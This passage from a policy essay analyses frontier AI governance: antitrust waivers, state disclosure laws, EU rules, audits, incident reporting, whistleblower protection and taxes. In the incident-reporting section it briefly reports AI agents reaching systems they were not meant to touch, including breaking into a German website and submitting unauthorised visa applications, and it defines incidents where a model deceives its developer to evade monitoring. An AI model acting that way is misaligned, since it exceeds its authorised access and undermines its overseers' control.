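Critics suspect that the largest developers want to protect their position. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few companies with shared commercial interests writing the rules behind an antitrust waiver. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request for a waiver a pretext for a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026) dismissed it as a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but they also proposed a way to structure safety talks. Such critics have good reason for concern, because companies have often used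 safety standards to keep competitors out.

Coordination can raise developers' earnings, as a cartel does. If both developers in the game agree to test, each earns 40 instead of 30. Customers still spend 100 and the whole gain comes from having fewer accidents, whereas a cartel gains at its customers' expense, through higher prices or worse products. A real slowdown could both reduce accidents and benefit companies at their customers' expense, since customers would wait longer for better models while the companies saved money on the race.

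An authority could look for signs of which effect is larger. A delay that ends when a model passes a published test is easier to defend than one that lasts until the companies decide to end it. The standards should be open and affordable to small developers, and the companies should not discuss prices or product plans. Having officials or independent evaluators present would help enforce this. Amodei mentioned government mediation as an alternative to a waiver.

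The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a group of competition experts. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance, including one who asked that agencies respond promptly to companies that submit a plan. These few opinions may not represent the profession, but they agree with what the officials said. One expert warned that if agencies start to weigh safety against competition, companies will soon ask them to weigh other social goals too.

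Another expert preferred that the government regulate AI in advance. Regulation would avoid much of the legal problem, because companies that each obey a rule have not made an agreement with one another. It would also bind developers that refuse to join a pledge, which a waiver cannot do.

Until there is such a rule, a business review letter on a specific plan looks like the best option. The Justice Department could use it to approve joint tests and shared warnings quickly and to refuse the parts that go too far. But the letter would not stop private lawsuits. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a plaintiff has already sued leading developers over an alleged agreement to slow AI down.

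## Duties to publish

A legal duty to publish also binds developers that would never sign a pledge. California, New York and Illinois require large developers of frontier AI to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, but let each developer decide how strict its framework is.

### How publishing is supposed to change a company

The theory is that if developers publish which tests they run and what they do about the results, business customers, insurers, researchers and job applicants would compare developers and favour the careful ones. Careless developers would then improve to win these groups back.

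The sales a developer loses by skipping tests depend on how many customers read the reports, how many of those readers notice, and how many of those then leave. These shares multiply. In the two-developer game, a developer that skips testing while its rival tests makes 80 in sales, and testing is the better choice only if skipping would lose it more than 20. Suppose half of its customers read the reports, 60% of those readers can tell that it skipped the tests, and half of those leave. It loses 80 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 12, so it keeps skipping the tests. If 70% read the reports, 70% of those could tell and 60% of those left, it would lose about 23.5 and start testing. A common format that helps more people understand the reports could therefore matter more than longer reports.

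A duty to publish can also fail at any step. A developer can leave out its worst results. Two developers can use such different tests that nobody can rank their models. Readers who see a difference may have no reason to act on it, since the people harmed by a hacking tool are rarely its buyers. And a developer under pressure may improve its documents without changing its models.

Publishing these reports also has benefits that don't depend on customers. Officials can use the reports to write better rules later, and a company that has to describe publicly how it decides whether to release a model must first agree on that process internally.

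A law requiring developers to publish safety information is unnecessary, according to an argument that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. If developers' safety is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers assume a silent developer is average, at 50, then every developer above 50 gains by publishing. Buyers then realise that those still silent average 25, so everyone above 25 publishes too, and this continues until only the least safe developers stay silent. But this works only if buyers notice silence and distrust it, and if developers know how safe their own models are.

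AI developers have not followed that pattern. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the researchers had changed the indicators and the list of companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The members of the Frontier Model Forum scored in the middle. The researchers suspect these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but see little to gain from a high one.

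### What developers must publish

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Its full duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same thresholds.

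| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, framework from January 2028 | August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Training compute | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the European Commission |
| Revenue for full duties | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | No threshold |
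| Safety framework | Public | Public, and "in detail" | Public | To the AI Office, with a public summary only where needed |
| Report on a new model | Public by the day of release | Public by the day of release | Public by the day of release, with machine-readable risk summaries | To the AI Office, with a public summary only where needed |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

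For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the European maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

The state laws list ten topics that a framework must cover. These topics include the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that apply once a model reaches them, the use of outside testers, the protection of model weights and the risks of internal use. None of the laws sets a threshold itself. A developer could meet the requirement on outside testers by truthfully stating that it seldom uses them.

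Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, also has to publish a short report with each new model. The report must give the developer's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. This basic version doesn't have to include evidence about whether the model is safe, but large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps they took under their framework. They can put all this in the system card.

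"Catastrophic" here covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that European rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, than any state law does.

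The state laws also have a gap, because their fines for failing to publish apply only to large developers. A company with little revenue but a very capable model, as Safe Superintelligence might become, would have to publish the basic report but would face no fine under these laws if it didn't.

### What only officials see

Large developers must send the states confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses the alternative schedule, while in New York the state office must agree to it. These summaries and reports of serious incidents are exempt from public records laws. The public will get yearly reports of anonymous incident totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Leaving out the names protects companies that report honestly, but it prevents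 customers from comparing developers.

Companies may also black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Readers therefore know that something is missing, which is one sign of justified secrecy. California and New York don't require the developer to show the full version to anyone independent, but Illinois lets its outside auditors read it. No state sets a date by which the secrecy must end.

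Under the European Code of Practice, most of the information goes to officials rather than the public. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the Code give their technical documentation to the AI Office on request. Within 14 days, they also give firms that build on their models the information those firms need. The Code recommends, but does not require, that signatories publish the documentation. Under the safety and security chapter, which the European Commission describes as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, signatories send their full framework and model reports to the AI Office. They publish summaries if these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

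Unlike the three state laws, European law requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content it used for training.

European law therefore relies mainly on a regulator that can read the documents and impose large fines. The American state laws rely more on customers, researchers and journalists, who can read a developer's framework but cannot demand the evidence behind it. A government could combine the two approaches by requiring developers to publish the framework and give a regulator the full results.

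### How three states set a national standard

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was much stricter. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025). His call for a more evidence-based approach led to the report by Bommasani and colleagues, and SB 53 followed with much narrower duties.

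New York then brought its law closer to California's. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December after negotiating changes, which became law in March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that text from California's law replaced much of the original act, including its threshold of training costs above $100 million. Illinois enacted its own law in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three states' laws as a common regulatory model.

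A framework on a public website can be read in every state, so a developer has little reason to write three versions. It will probably write one that meets the strictest wording. California requires developers to describe how they "approach" each topic, but New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" it. From January 2027, readers in California should therefore benefit from New York's wording too.

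OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. The state's House passed it unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. The companies may have supported it because it requires little they weren't already doing, or because it also applies to their rivals. CSIS reports that the strictest state bills have failed, while the more modest ones, which mirror what companies already do, have become law.

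According to SB 53, the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice. The law turned that norm into a requirement, which should mainly affect companies that lag behind or might otherwise stop publishing. In the cascade example, one developer gave up a shared practice, and this led all the others to drop it too. A law that keeps the first developer from dropping a practice could be worth having even if it changes nothing when it takes effect.

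### Could Washington override the states?

Federal pre-emption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

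An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. The administration needs a court ruling, a valid agency rule or an act of Congress. In March 2026 it sent Congress recommendations for a light-touch national law that would pre-empt state laws. Congress still hadn't agreed on a text in December, when the Associated Press reported on the competing proposals.

The states have prepared for a federal law. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and the state can let developers meet its incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard. If Congress set minimum duties to publish, Illinois could keep its extra requirements, but if it set a maximum at California's level, states could no longer try out stronger duties.

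### The first year of SB 53

The law has probably had its clearest effect on when developers publish. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and published its model card about three weeks later. A large developer that did this now with a new frontier model would break California law.

The contents of the reports are harder to attribute to SB 53. The largest developers had been publishing frameworks for a year or more before the law took effect, and they were subject to Europe's rules at the same time. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra included far more than the four summaries SB 53 requires.

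The first prominent accusation of a breach shows how hard it is to enforce a company's own promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model undermining human control. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act on its own over long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

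OpenAI had written the text, which gave some support to both readings. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, so an outside group that disagrees with a company's reading can do little more than complain publicly.

### Vague promises and selective reports

SB 53's fines encourage developers to make vague promises unless readers reward precise ones. A developer clearly breaks its word if it promises not to release a model that solves more than half of a named set of hacking tasks and then releases one, but it can hardly break a promise to consider further measures as appropriate.

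Two rules partly correct this. New York requires detail, and all three states require a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The second rule lets the public see when a developer weakens its commitments, but doesn't stop it from doing so. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and the law allows such a change if the developer explains it. A government that wanted precise promises would have to specify some of the content, for example by requiring a measurable threshold for each type of catastrophic risk.

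Developers can also choose what to report. The laws require a summary of the risk assessments carried out under a developer's framework, and the developer decides which assessments the framework includes. It could therefore leave out an alarming result from a test outside the framework, although it would break the law if it made a misleading statement about the risk. Developers also help to decide when a new report is due, because their frameworks explain how they judge whether a model has changed substantially. Legislators could limit selective reporting by requiring developers to register planned tests with an authority before running them.

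Even a complete summary may be impossible to check. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that a total score doesn't show whether a model did well because it is more capable, because the questions were in its training data, or because some questions were faulty. The researchers built a public collection of 10.7 million responses by 444 models to more than 160,000 test questions so that others could look for such faults.

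Illinois requires machine-readable summaries to help outsiders verify developers' claims, but a summary in any format leaves out detail. Publishing every question and answer from a test on biological weapons would be reckless, and would let developers train on the questions. Sending the answers to a regulator or an auditor instead would avoid most of the danger.

Rivals can also use published capability scores to judge how close they are to the leader. The state laws limit this problem somewhat because they require summaries of risk assessments rather than detailed scores. They also don't require developers to delay releases, so they do little to change which developers are ahead.

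### Lessons from restaurants and factories

Los Angeles County began putting hygiene grade cards in restaurant windows in 1998, with an A for inspection scores of 90 or more out of 100. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) used differences in when cities within the county adopted the cards to estimate their effects. Inspection scores rose by about 5%, and restaurants with an A gained about 6% in revenue while those with a C lost about 1%. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. For years this was the best evidence that all four steps could work.

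The result for illness has not held up. Using better hospital data, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades began. Illness then fell as the outbreak ended, including in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. Inspection scores may have risen because kitchens became cleaner, but inspectors may also have become more generous near the boundary for an A.

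Inspectors can also make grades useless by grading too generously. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) studied more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, and in New York a good score did little to predict how clean a restaurant would be at its next inspection.

Factories provide better evidence that publication can affect companies, though again the measurements are disputed. A 1986 federal law created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of how much of each listed chemical a plant releases every year. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out in June 1989. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others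 in their industries.

Reported releases fell by nearly half over roughly the first decade, but stricter air pollution laws also took effect in those years, and the plants were reporting their own figures. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that some large reported reductions did not appear in the monitor readings. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid also had an unnatural pattern of first digits, a common sign of inaccurate numbers.

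Like the chemical inventory, the AI laws rely on companies' own reports, but those reports are hard to compare, and easy comparison was the inventory's greatest strength. Anyone could rank two factories by the pounds of a chemical they released, but developers' summaries of catastrophic risk have no common unit. Governments could make comparison easier by requiring every developer to report a few facts, such as how many days outside testers had, whether they tested the final version of the model, and whether the company could remove their findings. A developer could still do well on these measures without making its models safer, but it would have to make concessions, such as giving testers more time, rather than just write a good summary.

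### The free-speech objection

American courts treat a law that forces someone to speak as a limit on free speech under the First Amendment. In *Zauderer* (1985) the Supreme Court allowed states to require purely factual and uncontroversial information in advertising, if the requirement helps prevent deception and isn't too burdensome. Other laws that compel speech usually have to pass a much stricter test.

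An assessment of catastrophic risk may fall outside it, because whether a model could contribute to 50 deaths is partly a prediction, and experts disagree about the answer. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California blocked part of a law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech, disinformation and similar material. The court thought the law made companies express opinions on controversial subjects. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided the same year, the court applied the First Amendment to risk reports that companies would have given only to the state, so keeping reports confidential doesn't remove the problem. xAI has already raised a free-speech objection to a separate California law on training data.

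Defenders of SB 53 can reply that safety test results are facts about a product, like a list of ingredients. They can add that the law dictates no conclusion, because developers choose their own thresholds and may report that the risk is low. But the social media companies could also use their own definitions, which weakens the second argument. A better argument is that the danger of a mass-casualty weapon or a major cyberattack gives a state a much stronger reason to act than disagreements over offensive posts do.

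The courts could accept the duty to publish test results but reject the duty to publish a judgement of the risk. The rest of SB 53 would remain in force after such a ruling, because its provisions are severable. Legislators are less likely to lose in court if they require facts, such as the methods used, the results and how much access testers had. Facts would also be easier to compare than judgements.

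### Is transparency enough for now?

Supporters of starting with transparency argue that governments know too little to write detailed rules. Bommasani and colleagues summed up their approach as "trust but verify". *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because prescriptive rules can't keep up with the technology. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe a dilemma: acting early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people unprotected. They expect SB 53 to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. They also think California needs better ways to evaluate models and to make sure it hears about serious incidents.

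*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objects that California's law has no systematic way to check whether a company follows its framework, so enforcement depends on press reports, tips from insiders and the Attorney General's suspicions. Newsom himself said that the law "does a little, not enough", according to the group.

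Both sides can be right about SB 53, because it could be a sensible first step but a poor final law. The case for starting with transparency is strongest if governments use what they learn to strengthen the rules, and it does not support a federal law that would stop them from doing so. The case was also stronger before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which showed that some of the risks were no longer hypothetical.

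Verification is the most urgent addition to these duties, because customers can't reward careful testing if they have only the developer's word that it happened. Illinois will be the first state to require verification. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois will require large developers to have an annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York does. The requirement starts in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

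## Audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection

A developer's published reports are more useful if someone else can check them. Governments can require outside audits, make developers report accidents, and protect employees who reveal what their employer has hidden.

### What an AI audit covers

Illinois's annual audits start in January 2028, and the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which contains the bill's wording as of May, bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the result. The auditor may read everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer published with redactions. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

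The auditor must determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on safety frameworks and reports. It also assesses internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough authority. Because each developer writes its own framework, a company with an undemanding one could pass the audit even if its model is dangerous.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state, according to National Law Review's account of the signed Act. The May text also let the developer redact the copy that officials can request. If the developer redacted as much as that text allowed, the auditor would be the only outsider to have read the full report.

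California is setting standards for AI auditors without requiring anyone to use them. Governor Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) tells a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an auditor, taking account of false statements, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

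A voluntary audit in California may still help a developer that is sued over harm from a model. Under SB 813, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence in such a case, though not conclusive, so how much it helps depends on how the courts treat it.

The federal government has asked for the quickest start to external audits. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that the six companies behind its September Accord had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says Trump's Super Intelligence Force set this deadline. The agreement is voluntary, so a company that missed the deadline would not be breaking the law.

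The companies' minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start work a month before there is an agreed standard to audit against. Under the Accord, they are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Such an audit would catch a model that escapes its test environment, but not a powerful hacking tool that works as intended.

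### Who picks the auditor: the Gujarat experiment

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of an alternative, run with the state's pollution regulator at 473 plants. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the usual system. Each of the others got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers back-checked the auditors by repeating a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

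Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors had also reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit. Under the new system, they were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives rather than their character.

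Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest drop compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show what random assignment alone would have achieved.

Increasing the number of inspections had much less effect. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same economists more than doubled the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants in Gujarat and found little change in average emissions. The regulator was already using its own judgement to visit the worst polluters, so the extra visits mostly went to plants it was unlikely to punish.

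The same incentives should apply to AI auditors. An auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed, so Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the result solves only part of the problem. The state could collect the fees and assign the auditors. Because there are few developers and few qualified auditors, a lottery might often pick a firm that works for a rival or has a conflict of interest. Assigning auditors by rotation may therefore be more practical.

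Gujarat's back-checks would be harder to copy in AI audits. Two engineers can measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, but two auditors may sincerely disagree about whether a safety team has enough authority. Auditors could still rerun a sample of a developer's tests on a stored copy of the same model. Gujarat's methods would therefore be most useful for audits that check the number of test failures, the version tested and how much time outside testers had.

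Honest reports also led to cleaner plants in Gujarat because the regulator could close a plant or have its electricity cut off. Illinois relies on fines, and if these are small compared with the value of an early release, more accurate audits may change developers' conduct less.

### What counts as an incident

Audits happen on a schedule, while incident reports should reach officials soon after something goes wrong. California, New York and Illinois use closely related definitions of a "critical safety incident". In the Illinois text, there are four kinds:

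- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

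These definitions exclude a lot. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report it under the first heading until someone was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known deaths or injuries and far less than $1 billion of damage, so it would count only if the models had deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth heading describes.

Smaller incidents from 2026 are even less likely to qualify. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. In May, OpenAI's agents broke into a German website and turned it into a message board for one another. OpenAI officials knew for weeks without disclosing it, according to a Reuters report cited in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin,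 2026). Neither event was a catastrophe, but both showed that agents could reach systems their developers had not meant them to touch.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and in that case the developer must tell an authority that can respond, such as the police.

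Developers can meet a short deadline without being careless if the first report is brief. Illinois initially requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies and a short description, and the developer can add to its report later. Such a rule requires very little work from a developer in the first three days and could give officials time to warn others, so California's 15 days look too long for a fast-moving cyberattack.

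The European Union's Code of Practice sets different deadlines for reporting incidents, depending on the type of harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Cybersecurity breaches include the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out of the company, whether or not anyone is hurt.

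State officials can pass these confidential incident reports to legislators and the federal government. Illinois must also let members of the public report incidents. A company could therefore report an AI agent's attack on its systems even if the developer did not. However, officials need many reports to see patterns, and they won't get enough under a definition that leaves out most near misses.

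The US government may go further. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that the force was considering making incident reports compulsory, and gave the visa applications as an example. A revised version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

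### Looking inside the company

The confidential summaries of risk from internal use that developers file under the state laws are the only regular reports on unreleased models. California's go to its Office of Emergency Services, and Illinois's go to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). Only officials with a specific need to know may read the Illinois summaries.

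A three-month schedule is slow compared with current development. A summary sent at the end of September 2026 would have described the risks of using GPT-6 Astra inside OpenAI after the public already had the model. The laws also call for a summary of "any" assessment the developer has made, so a company that has done little assessment can send very little. Officials could improve these reports by asking developers for a short notice when they start using a much more capable model, and a full assessment later.

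Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office has been able to demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models without waiting for a report. If these don't show whether a provider is complying, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, through an API or with access to the source code. A provider that refuses access or gives misleading information risks a large fine under the AI Act.

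None of the three American state laws gives officials a comparable power to test a model. The AI Office has had its new powers for only four months, too short a time to judge whether it will use them firmly. It needs staff who can design a useful evaluation, and it may face a dispute over whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally.

### Why employees matter

Employees may know what a developer left out of the information it gave auditors, so protecting whistleblowers can raise the chance that a regulator discovers a hidden practice. In the earlier example, a company obeys a ban only if the chance of detection is at least 45%. Suppose inspectors alone would catch a violation 20% of the time, and each employee who knows about it has an independent 2% chance of reporting it without protection and a 5% chance with protection.

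| Employees who know | Chance of detection | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Ten, none protected | 35% | Hides |
| Ten, all protected | 52% | Complies |
| Ten, only four protected | 42% | Hides |
| Four, all protected | 35% | Hides |

A small change in each person's willingness to speak can thus matter more than it seems. But the third row shows the drawback of protecting only some employees, and the fourth shows how a company might respond by telling fewer people. Working with such a small team would probably raise the cost of hiding. In this example, that cost would have to rise from 10 to just over 30 before the company obeyed the ban.

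The state laws resemble the third row of the table. California and Illinois protect "covered employees", whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor, or an engineer on another team who happens to find a concealed test result, may not qualify. The report must concern either a violation of the law or a substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. A worker who reveals a smaller danger has to rely on other whistleblower laws. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section and leaves the matter to the state's general labour law.

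California protects employees who report a problem to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate or correct it, but not employees who go to a newspaper. Large developers in California and Illinois must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, which can solve problems early but gives the company a chance to prepare its defence.

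A dispute at OpenAI shows why employees might need legal protection and how hard such cases are for outsiders to judge. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the company fired three employees in the autumn of 2026. One of them said they had lost their jobs for putting safety above the company's near-term interests, but this is only one side's account. Under California's law, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. A report is protected only if it is the right kind and made to the right person.

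These laws protect people from punishment but don't reward them. By contrast, the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. A similar reward in California would be at most $300,000, or 30% of the maximum fine for a single violation, which could be less than the value of the shares a senior researcher gives up by leaving. European law protects a wider group, including contractors, former employees and job applicants, and in some circumstances it also protects people who go public. Its whistleblower rules have covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026.

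### Can verification end secrecy?

Advocates of compulsory audits have good reason to want them soon. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. This difficulty also limits what an auditor can certify. An audit can confirm that a developer ran a test and recorded the result correctly, but nobody knows whether the model would behave the same way outside the test.

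Qualified auditors are also scarce. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start date gives the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise, while the Accord's signatories had four weeks. If every large developer needs an auditor at once, the easiest firms to hire may be general accountants who can check that documents exist but can't judge whether a test was good. California's criteria for expert auditors are due by the day Illinois's duty begins, so Illinois developers may have to choose an auditor before California has designated any.

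Some critics think watchdogs are too close to the companies. Dan Hendrycks, who signed a public statement attacking Anthropic's safety record, said several AI safety groups had privately agreed with it but feared losing relationships or funding if they signed. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes him as concluding that Anthropic had "almost, but not entirely" captured the organisations meant to hold it accountable. The groups are unnamed, so outsiders can't check the claim. But an evaluator that depends on a developer for access or money does have something to lose by criticising it.

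Having governments appoint and pay evaluators would reduce that dependence. In November 2026, a report commissioned by Newsom proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. In Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside these companies to test models before internal or external use, while two competing bills rely on private verification organisations. Government evaluators wouldn't need a developer to rehire them, but agencies would have to compete with AI companies for experts, and some evaluators may hope to work for those companies later.

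Another problem is that a frank audit or incident report could help an injured person prove in a lawsuit that the developer knew about a danger. A developer that fears this may ask fewer questions, write less down or route the work through its lawyers, so a rule meant to expose practices could make them harder to see. American aviation law partly solves this by barring parties in damages suits from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence, while letting them prove the underlying facts in other ways. A similar rule for AI incident reports would encourage candour without excusing the developer from liability.

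Audits also favour large companies. A $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.025% for one that earns $20 billion. The Illinois law exempts smaller developers through a revenue threshold, but this leaves some capable models unaudited. A government could instead charge audit fees in proportion to revenue, so that it could audit a small developer of a dangerous model without driving the company out of business.

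Verification can ease competitive pressure if the penalty for skipping tests is large enough. In the two-developer game, a fine of 25 did not deter skipping when the government discovered only half of all skipped tests. If audits and tips raised the detection rate to 90%, the same fine would cost a developer who skips 22.5 on average, more than the 20 it gains by skipping, and both developers would test. A fine of 15 would be too small even if the government discovered every skipped test.

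## Taxes, subsidies and liability

Governments can change what a decision costs a developer and still let the developer make it. A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is a charge equal to the cost of the harm an activity does to other people. A factory taxed for the damage from each tonne of smoke will cut its smoke whenever doing so costs less than the tax, and officials don't have to tell it how.

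### What a charge rewards

In the two-developer game, a developer that skips testing loses 20 on average from its own accidents. Suppose these accidents also cost bystanders 30. A Pigouvian tax would charge 30 for releasing an untested model. The table compares this with a charge of 30 for training any model, which is roughly how a tax on computing power works, and with a 30% tax on sales. In every row, the rival tests its model.

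| Charge | Developer tests | Developer skips | Gain from skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 30 for an untested release | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| 30 for training any model | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 30% of sales | 25 | 36 | 11 |

The tax on training is the same whether or not a developer tests its models, so skipping tests is as profitable as before. The sales tax slightly weakens the incentive to release early because it takes part of the extra sales an early release brings, but it would have to reach two-thirds of sales before developers no longer gained by skipping tests. Only the charge on untested releases rewards developers for testing.

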